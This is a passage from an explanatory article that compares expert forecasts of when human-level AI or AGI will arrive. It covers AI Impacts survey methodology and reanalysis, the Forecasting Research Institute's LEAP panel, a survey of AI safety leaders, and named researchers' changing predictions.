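The effect also appears with nearer, more familiar milestones. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's whole job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. But when others were asked for the year when that chance would reach 50%, roughly 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier. In 2016 the researchers saw the same effect in every forecasting question and in their pilot studies.

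Nobody knows why this happens in the AI surveys. People may take the numbers in a question as a hint. A list of 10, 20 and 50 years could make 50 years seem a reasonable time to wait, while someone asked to fill in the number of years can write 15. It's also unknown which format gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give both equal weight. This is a sensible compromise, but the combined date could still be wrong. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed-probability questions, so their dates are probably earlier than a mixture would have produced.

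### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. To combine answers about different years, the researchers need to estimate what each respondent would have said about all the other years.

They do this by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This gives a smooth curve that starts at 0% today and rises towards 100%. The probability that the milestone has arrived within $t$ years is

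$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx.$$

Here $k$ controls the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. If a person gives probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the years $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, a computer looks for the values of $k$ and $\theta$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

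$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i-F(t_i)\bigr)^2.$$

The median answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with $k=1.5$ and $\theta=16.9$ fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those times. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting reduced this person's 10% chance of a longer wait to 0.02%.

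The researchers then take the average of everyone's probabilities for each year, which produces the aggregate forecast. Suppose three respondents' curves give these probabilities:

| Respondent | By 2040 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Bo | 90% | 99% |
| Carmen | 20% | 90% |
| Dev | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 40% | 73% |
| Median | 20% | 90% |

For 2040, Bo's confidence pulls the mean up to twice the median. For 2080, Dev's doubts pull the mean below the median. Both are valid summaries, but the mean reflects how far the outlying respondents are from the rest, while the median is the middle answer. The median therefore tends to be lower than the mean for early dates and higher for late ones, which makes the group look more certain about when the milestone will arrive.

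Averaging years instead of probabilities would give useless results. In 2023 AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, so the mean of the raw answers for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, though the median was 70.

The 2116 date for FAOL is also partly an extrapolation. Respondents who got fixed-year questions gave probabilities only up to 2073, for which their median answer was 10%. The year when their curves cross 50% therefore depends on the mathematical shape of the curves as well as on their answers.

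### Adamczewski's reanalysis

When the 2023 results came out, Joshua Blake complained in the discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that the gamma curve was a strong assumption, and he wanted someone to check how much it mattered. Later in 2024, Adamczewski wrote new software to analyse the survey and tried many alternatives to the curve.

The type of curve mattered very little. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's points, and the aggregate forecast hardly moved. He also tried a different measure of fit, which penalises a curve much more heavily if it turns a person's 90% into 99.98%. That made little difference either, although the original measure had produced extremely bad fits for more than 15% of respondents. Most of the other fits were acceptable.

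Using the median instead of the mean had a large effect, and so did combining the answers about tasks and occupations. Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. Because fewer people answered about FAOL, he draws repeatedly from their answers until the two groups are the same size. These are the years in which the curves reach 20%, 50% and 80%:

| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
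|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His calculation for FAOL gives 2110 at the 50% point, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843 because opinion is so divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of answers near 0% and another near 100%. Their average is close to 50%, although few people think the chances are even. A minority who expect full automation very late or never can keep the average below 80% for centuries.

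The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either original curve. Averaging the two groups couldn't by itself produce a date earlier than both, so the shift must come mostly from the switch to the median. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is the better choice. He picked it largely for convenience, since it gives the same result whether one takes the middle probability or the middle year. His 2103 date therefore deserves less weight than its place in the headline suggests.

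He is moderately confident about combining the two questions, mainly because of how people use the results. He looked at 20 articles that cited the January 2024 preprint. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and 13 gave neither. A single combined date makes it harder to pick the more convenient of the two. But the combined date, 2073, is a compromise between two answers that may be about different things. If respondents misunderstood one question, the date from the other is better than one in the middle.

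Of the changes, he is most confident about showing the range of the middle half of respondents, who gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for automation by 2048 and between 25% and 100% by 2103. Changing the wording can move the 50% year by decades, but the experts disagree widely under any of these methods.

### Half of all tasks, or nearly all?

The puzzle of HLMI and FAOL is that two similar milestones have very different dates. The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues shows how much the date should move when the milestone really does get harder. They asked the same respondents when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. The table gives the median number of years from 2018:

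| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, using any number of systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, using any number of systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% of tasks, using any number of systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 90% of tasks, using one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, using one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% of tasks moved the median date from 2028 to 2068, and more than half of that change came between 90% and 99%. A respondent could therefore expect AI to transform most work by the early 2040s and still give a very late date for a machine that can do everything. Requiring one system to do all the tasks mattered much less than the share of tasks required, adding about seven years at 90% and none at 99%.

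Five of the 164 respondents who completed the survey indicated that AI would never do half of all tasks, and 15 indicated that it would never do 99% of them. The researchers left these answers out, so the dates for 99% are slightly too early to represent the whole group.

These answers are more consistent with each other than those about HLMI and FAOL. Each person saw all the thresholds in ascending order, so it was obvious that each set of tasks was harder than the one before. The median respondent also thought AI could already do 21.5% of tasks and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. This roughly agrees with a 50% chance of reaching half of all tasks within ten years.

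But the agreement doesn't extend to other surveys. The 2016 AI Impacts survey put HLMI in 2061, seven years before the 2018 survey's date for 99% of tasks, even though HLMI requires every task and a higher standard of performance. Question format can't explain the gap, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues used fixed-probability questions, which usually produce earlier dates. The different respondents and definitions probably matter, so it would be a mistake to place dates from separate surveys on one scale of difficulty.

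### Could the missing 85% change the date?

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In the same online discussion, a commenter who had run surveys said that some leading medical journals expect a response rate of at least 60%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the important question is how strongly people's opinions affect whether they take part. Response rates differed between demographic groups by at most about 1.5-fold, and he thought it implausible that opinions about AI risk made people three times as likely to answer an invitation about "progress in AI".

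His reasoning also applies to dates. Half of the respondents who were asked fixed-probability questions gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If such people were 1.5 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only 40% of the people invited, and the true median would be at about the 58th percentile of the replies. Since the 85th percentile was 50 years, the median would rise from 20 years to perhaps 25. If they were three times as likely to reply, it would rise to a little over 30. Switching to fixed-year questions moves the median even more, from 20 years to 40.

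The researchers also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't replied. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the others, and authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. These figures fit what Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She had ignored her own invitation and thought junior people were more likely to respond. But neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI forecasts, though the groups compared had only about 35 to 65 people each, too few to detect a small effect.

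Bias from opinions is harder to check than bias from careers, because nobody can look up the views of people who don't answer. In an October 2025 post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace says that some people do decline because of their opinions. The 2024 invitation included a link where people could explain why they declined. Only 12 used it, and two of them gave reasons that included preventing the effects they expected such research to have. Grace acknowledges that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. More money may not be enough, since the response rate if anything went down when she offered $100 in an earlier round.

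The low response rate leaves some doubt, but it would move the HLMI date by decades only if experts' opinions were very strongly linked to whether they replied.

### The funders and the questions about extinction

Scientific American also reported that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and regards AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many came from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

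These objections mainly concern the questions about AI's consequences. Respondents asked when HLMI would arrive didn't have to assume that it ever would, and could answer "never." In her 2025 post, Grace says that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias. The team also kept the question that produced the 2116 date, which it would have had good reason to drop if it wanted a frighteningly early date.

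Mitchell's complaint that the survey left out AI ethics conferences is stronger. The results describe authors at six venues, and nobody knows whether researchers elsewhere would give the same dates.

### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Some respondents had trouble with probabilities. In the 2023 survey, 206 people gave at least one set of answers in which the chance that a milestone had been reached fell over time, which is impossible. AI Impacts removed these answers, 555 out of nearly 18,000. In the 2018 survey, 41 of 157 experts gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for at least one uncertain event in the next few years, such as the arrival of highly automated cars.

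Grace and colleagues accept that experts often forecast badly, and that respondents who disagree so widely can't all be near the truth, but they argue that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. This works when some people guess too early and others too late, so that their errors cancel out. But more than 800 people answered the HLMI question in each format, and the averages were still 17 and 34 years. At least one of those averages must be badly wrong as a measure of what the experts believe, and surveying more people wouldn't fix it.

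Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyse the questions carefully, and the survey doesn't require them to justify their answers. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates. She argues that governments have to guess about AI anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but not to trust a particular year.

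The objection about wording is the most damaging, and AI Impacts lists inconsistent answers first among the survey's weaknesses. Using several wordings reveals the problem but doesn't solve it. Changes over time are more reliable than the dates, because AI Impacts has used nearly the same questions since 2016, and a misleading phrase should affect every round similarly. The 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 is therefore better evidence about expert opinion than either 2060 or 2047. This holds only if the method of analysis also stays the same. Adamczewski says AI Impacts plans to use his software for later surveys, so their dates may not be comparable with the older ones unless the same method produced both.

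## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, unlike the AI Impacts surveys, so it can show whether individuals change their minds. The institute launched the panel in June 2025, sends its members five or six questions about once a month, and plans to continue for at least three years.

### Who is on the panel

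The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how it found them and how many completed at least one of the first three rounds:

| Group | Where the institute looked | Took part |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors of different ages, authors of top-rated conference papers | 76 |
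| AI industry staff | Contributors to leading models, employees of well-funded AI companies | 76 |
| Economists | Most-cited authors on AI and technology, a panel of leading US economists, conferences on the economics of AI | 68 |
| Policy researchers | Research staff at institutions such as RAND and Brookings | 119 |

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom worked hard on the institute's earlier projects.

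Computer scientists make up less than a quarter of the experts, so LEAP covers a much wider range of professions than the AI Impacts surveys, but profession seems to matter less than one might expect. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups on questions where one answer clearly implies more AI progress than another. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would do so by chance. Economists were not notably sceptical and industry staff were not notably optimistic, although groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences.

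The institute's lists contained about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people, or 7%, completed a survey. That is about half the response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but LEAP takes far more time. The panel's other 59 experts presumably joined because invited colleagues recommended them.

Those who joined also differed from those who were on the lists. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the respondents but only 14% of the people the institute set out to represent, while staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of the respondents and 18% of that target group. The institute corrects for this by weighting, which counts answers from over-represented groups less and answers from under-represented groups more. The weights made no meaningful difference to the main results, but they can only correct for traits that the institute recorded. If the lab employees who joined are more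 worried or more hopeful than their colleagues, giving their answers more weight does not correct for that difference.

The experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the most accurate forecasters can win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with perhaps 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. Panellists must also explain their answers in writing. This probably makes their forecasts more careful, but a prize for accuracy is a weak incentive for questions about 2050.

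### What the same people can show twice

The panellists answer both short-range and long-range questions, so researchers can use the accuracy of their short-range answers to decide whose long-range answers deserve attention. If the panellists who best predicted 2026 also expected AGI earlier than everyone else, that would be some reason to take early dates more seriously. It would be far from proof, since skill at predicting next year's test scores may not extend to predicting the 2040s.

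The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to check the panel's short-term forecasts. After the fourth round, in late 2025, its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* noted that the median expert had substantially underestimated progress on a hard programming test.

Panels also have drawbacks. The number of experts who finished the survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second, then by another 4% in the third. By the eighth round, 264 of the experts and superforecasters who had answered the first remained. If the people who leave are less enthusiastic about AI than those who stay, the panel will become more enthusiastic even if no individual does. Comparing the same 264 people avoids this problem. The institute also publishes the results of each round, so panellists can see what the others think. Some may then move closer to the group, and a change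 in the average would partly reflect the influence of the published results.

### A percentage that wasn't a probability

In the first round, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can plan and book a family holiday and handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The "moderate" scenario lies in between.

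The institute asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. It did not ask how likely each scenario was. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow".

Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected on an online forum, including in the comments on the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. One compared the mistake to reading a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he will win, when a lead like that would make his chance much higher.

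An invented panellist, Hana, shows how far apart the two numbers can be. She thinks rapid progress has a 16% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Averaging over the two cases, she predicts that the share choosing "rapid" will be

$$0.16 \times 90\% + 0.84 \times 10\% \approx 23\%.$$

Hana could also reason that rapid progress probably won't happen, so the most likely share is 10%. Or she could misread the question and give her own probability, 16%. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread it. Three people with the same beliefs could therefore answer 10%, 16% and 23%, and nobody can tell from the answers which method each panellist used.

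The institute asked panellists to predict a vote of the panel because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest to the truth. A vote gives a definite result, so the researchers can score the predictions and award prizes. They defended the method but changed the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". That is accurate, but most readers want to know how likely rapid progress is, and the figure doesn't measure that. One critic suggested asking panellists for their own probability as well, which would have solved the problem but made the survey slightly longer.

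One critic also objected to the scenarios, arguing that even the "slow" one was very ambitious and that offering nothing slower would push people towards high expectations. A LEAP researcher replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already arrived. If informed people disagree about whether a scenario describes the present, their forecasts of when it will arrive are hard to compare.

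### Why they expect fast or slow progress

In written explanations of their answers to this question, panellists who expected rapid progress often pointed to how steadily systems had improved as companies used more data and computing power. Some extrapolated from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and many thought that AI would soon help to improve AI, which would speed up progress.

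Those who expected slow progress often mentioned physical limits, such as energy supply and the cost of computing, as well as a need for better training data. They also often said that even moderate progress would require a "massive paradigm shift", meaning a fundamentally different kind of AI, which they didn't expect soon.

Others thought AI's effects would be slow to spread even if the technology improved quickly. One expert argued that the slow parts of an economy do more damage when the rest speeds up, just as a blockage in the Suez Canal does more damage when there is more shipping. There might be thousands of bottlenecks that nobody will notice until everything around them gets faster. This is a good reason to expect a delay between AGI and its full economic effects, but a weaker reason to expect AGI itself to come late, unless the bottlenecks also affect AI research.

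Panellists often drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. One wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years, and another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". A third found the progress over roughly the same period "qualitatively immense" and thought it could lead to highly autonomous systems.

Murphy and colleagues also found that, across all the LEAP questions where panellists gave a range, 51% of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty.

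### When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists?

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in LEAP's eighth round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI directly. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than about nine in ten colleagues) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
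- Running it costs no more than five times as much as paying people for equivalent work.

For example, if a translator earns $50 an hour, the system can cost up to $250 for the amount of translation they do in an hour. The year 2025 matters because professionals may get better at their jobs by using AI, which would raise the standard if the year weren't fixed.

The word "every" makes the definition strict. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still not count if it were only average at air traffic control. In other ways the definition is easier to meet than the AI Impacts surveys' HLMI, which includes physical tasks and has to cost less than human workers.

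As with the scenarios, the institute asked about the panel's future opinion, in this case whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. This time it asked for a probability, so the answers are easier to interpret. But agreement could come years after the technology if experts argue over whether it meets the definition, and a system that a company keeps for its own use wouldn't count at all. The question also assumes that there will still be a panel to ask, and many of the people who would vote in 2065 are small children now.

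The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These years apply only if the panel agrees at some point this century, so multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
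|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$. This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the experts' overall median is about 2057 or 2058.

This is only an estimate, because the 80% and the 50% are medians of separate sets of answers, and the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Three invented panellists show why:

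| Panellist | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Farid | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Gita | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panellist's overall chance is 50%. With other numbers, the product could be too high instead. The institute could calculate the exact figure by multiplying each panellist's answers together and then taking the median of the results.

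A date in the late 2050s is about ten years later than the 2047 that AI Impacts reported for HLMI in 2023, even though AI had improved a great deal in between. The two surveys asked different people about different milestones, and smaller changes than these have moved the date by decades, so the gap doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic. The question format probably doesn't explain the gap, because LEAP's panellists named years, which usually produces earlier dates than asking for probabilities.

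The superforecasters' earlier date is slightly surprising. In the 2025 rounds they mostly agreed with the experts, but where the two groups differed, the superforecasters expected less progress in 86% of cases. They then raised their expectations of AI's impact more than the experts did.

### Nine months of changing minds

The institute knows this because it repeated a question from the first round, about how important AI will be in 2040. Panellists rated it on the "technological Richter scale", which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is for changes as big as the rise of humans. Each panellist spread 100% across the levels, and these are the average levels they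 expected:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

As a group, the experts raised their forecasts by a modest fifth of a level. About 15% raised theirs by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one. A one-off survey would not have shown these changes.

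In 2025, 38% of the experts chose "technology of the century" as the likeliest level, more than chose any other. That share rose to 53% in 2026. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

Despite its title, the institute's report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares new forecasts with earlier ones only on AI's impact, so these figures don't show that panellists moved their AGI dates earlier. A panellist could expect AI to matter more because people are adopting it faster, without changing their view of when AGI will arrive. LEAP can measure a change in AGI dates once it repeats the AGI question.

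The next round, in May and June 2026, covered major risks. Panellists had to assume that a given scenario would happen, which avoided the earlier confusion over predicted votes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

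### 59 AI safety leaders

A survey in February 2026 produced a much earlier date. It was held before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival. The organisers published the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to share them.

Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. They asked respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

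The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. No one gave a year later than 2045. Among the 48 who also named a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

So these respondents' median is around 25 years earlier than the estimate for LEAP's experts. The summit's definition includes physical work and LEAP's doesn't, but that can't explain the gap, because several respondents said including manual jobs had made their dates later, by one to three years in one case. The summit's definition is easier to meet in other ways. It leaves out the hardest 10% of roles, whereas LEAP's includes every non-physical occupation. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks added 25 years to the median wait. LEAP's panellists also had to allow time for a system to go on sale and for most of the panel to accept it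 as AGI.

The choice of respondents probably explains a large part of the gap too. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has less reason to spend a career preparing for it, and is less likely to be invited to this summit. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. One critic said the organisers had mainly invited people from a single cluster of opinion, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the group was selected this way but doubted that the summit's reading material had influenced the answers much.

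The safety leaders' range of 2031 to 2036 measures how closely the 59 respondents agreed with each other, while LEAP's range of 2039 to 2065 measures how unsure the typical expert was. The safety leaders' narrower range therefore doesn't mean that they were more certain than LEAP's experts.

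## Named researchers and company heads who gave dates

Surveys and panels mostly publish answers without names. Some well-known researchers and company heads have given dates publicly, often more than once, so anyone can check how their forecasts changed and what reasons they gave.

| Person | When | Milestone | Forecast | Later statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | December 2009 | Human-level AI | 2025 to 2028 | September 2026: 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 |
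| Geoffrey Hinton | Before 2023 | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years or more | May 2023: 5 to 20 years |
| Yoshua Bengio | Before 2023 | Human-level AI | Decades or centuries | June 2023: 5 to 20 years, for superhuman AI |
| Yann LeCun | March 2024 | Human-level AI | At least a decade, probably much more | October 2024: several years, if not a decade |
| Demis Hassabis | Until 2025 | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | 5 to 10 years | Early 2026: 3 to 5 years; October 2026: 2 to 3 years |
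| Dario Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | 2026 at the earliest | January 2026: 1 to 2 years at the earliest |
| Sam Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | A few thousand days, maybe longer | February 2026: early versions maybe a couple of years away |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade | February 2026: no new date, but coding agents now work |

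Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Legg and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought. Amodei runs Anthropic and Altman runs OpenAI, which Karpathy helped found.

Legg has kept almost the same date since 2009. Hinton and Bengio moved their forecasts much earlier after language models improved. LeCun and Karpathy gave later dates than most of their colleagues in the industry. The company heads' forecasts follow these patterns less closely.

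### Legg's date has hardly moved

Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) records that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028 and was 90% confident it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Like Kurzweil, he reasoned from computing power, and he expected computers that do $10^{18}$ calculations per second to be common by 2020. No machine in the standard ranking of supercomputers reached that speed until 2022, so he was somewhat too optimistic about hardware.

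At the end of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged but described it more exactly. It was a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, and it had a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. The mode is the single most likely year, and the mean is the average arrival date. Counting in years from the start of 2012,

$$\text{mode}=e^{\mu-\sigma^2}=13,\qquad \text{mean}=e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}=16.$$

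Solving these gives $\sigma\approx0.37$ and a median, $e^{\mu}$, of about 15 years. Legg therefore saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by about the end of 2026. The same forecast could be quoted as 2025, 2026 or 2028, depending on whether one used the mode, median or mean.

In September 2026 Legg still gave a 50% chance by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026; roughly, "DeepMind co-founder warns that AI's abilities must not outrun safety"), which reports an interview in the Financial Times. His 2011 curve put about 48% of the probability on dates before September 2026. With those dates ruled out, the curve's median moves to around 2031. To keep 2028 as his median, Legg must have become more optimistic about how much is left to do, or be forecasting something easier.

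Legg may well be forecasting something easier than the "human-level" AI he predicted in 2009. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can do the mental tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have achieved, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years later. The term "human-level" could describe either minimal or full AGI.

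Legg also rejected two claims that AGI had already arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the world had entered the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg thought Astra could do some impressive things but didn't meet even OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable mental work.

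### Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He soon gave a range of 5 to 20 years, but said he had little confidence in it.

Hinton's main reason was a comparison with the brain. The largest language models had perhaps a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion, yet a model like GPT-4 stored far more facts than any one person knows. He concluded that their learning method might be better than the brain's. Identical copies of a model can also learn from different data and share the results at once, which people can't do.

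Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. In June 2023 he estimated that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away. The next month he told a US Senate committee that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Language models had improved much faster than he expected, and he thought they mainly lacked careful, deliberate reasoning.

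The midpoint of Hinton's range fell by more than two-thirds, from 40 years to about 12. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts respondents shortened their expected wait for HLMI by a bit more than a third. Hinton's and Bengio's explanations make it more plausible that the new systems also caused the survey's shift, but the two are old colleagues who discuss such things with each other, so their opinions aren't independent. Their new range is also very wide, running from 2028 to 2043 when counted from 2023.

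### Hassabis, Amodei and Altman

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

Hassabis was the most cautious of the three. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (roughly, "Hassabis changes his line on AGI"; 程, 2026) reports that he long said AGI was five to ten years away, shortened this to three to five in early 2026, and told The Wall Street Journal two to three in October. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives his new date as 2028 or perhaps 2029. Five to ten years from 2025 would have been 2030 to 2035, so his date moved several years earlier in little more than a year.

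Demis Hassabis reserves the term AGI for a system that has the brain's full range of abilities and can think of something new. He regards rising scores on fixed tests as improvements at narrow tasks. In February 2026 he proposed a test that Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls the Einstein Test. The machine receives only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901, and has to work out for itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. A machine that could make discoveries of that quality with modern training data might still fail, because so little text survives from before 1901.

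What Hassabis calls AGI sounds much like what Legg calls full AGI, but Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029, while Legg's figures imply a date between about 2031 and 2034. They differ even though they co-founded the same laboratory and have presumably seen many of the same unreleased systems.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In an October 2024 essay he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company with making a prediction but puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

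In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. His earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027 or 2028 in 15 months. Because "as early as" sets no latest date, he could repeat the forecast every year without being wrong, so the change doesn't quite amount to a failed prediction. His main reason has been that AI systems improve steadily with scale. He has said that extending the curves by eye leads to 2026 or 2027, and he expects AI that writes code to speed up progress further.

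Altman also bases his forecasts on scaling. He wrote in September 2024 that deep learning had worked and got predictably better with scale, and that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 to 3,000 days, superintelligence would arrive between March 2030 and December 2032. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. A year later, at a summit in Delhi, he said early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. His date for superintelligence seems to have moved earlier, although early versions could arrive well before full superintelligence.

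### LeCun and Karpathy expected a longer wait

LeCun thinks that language models of any size learn too little about how the physical world works to reach human level. In March 2024 he expected human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer. By October he said "several years if not a decade". He calculated that Altman's estimate of a few thousand days meant at least six years and perhaps nine, and wrote that the two of them didn't disagree, but added that it could easily take much longer.

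Two men whom the press usually presents as opposites gave nearly the same range of dates. They differ much more on whether to expect AGI from current methods and on how likely very late dates are.

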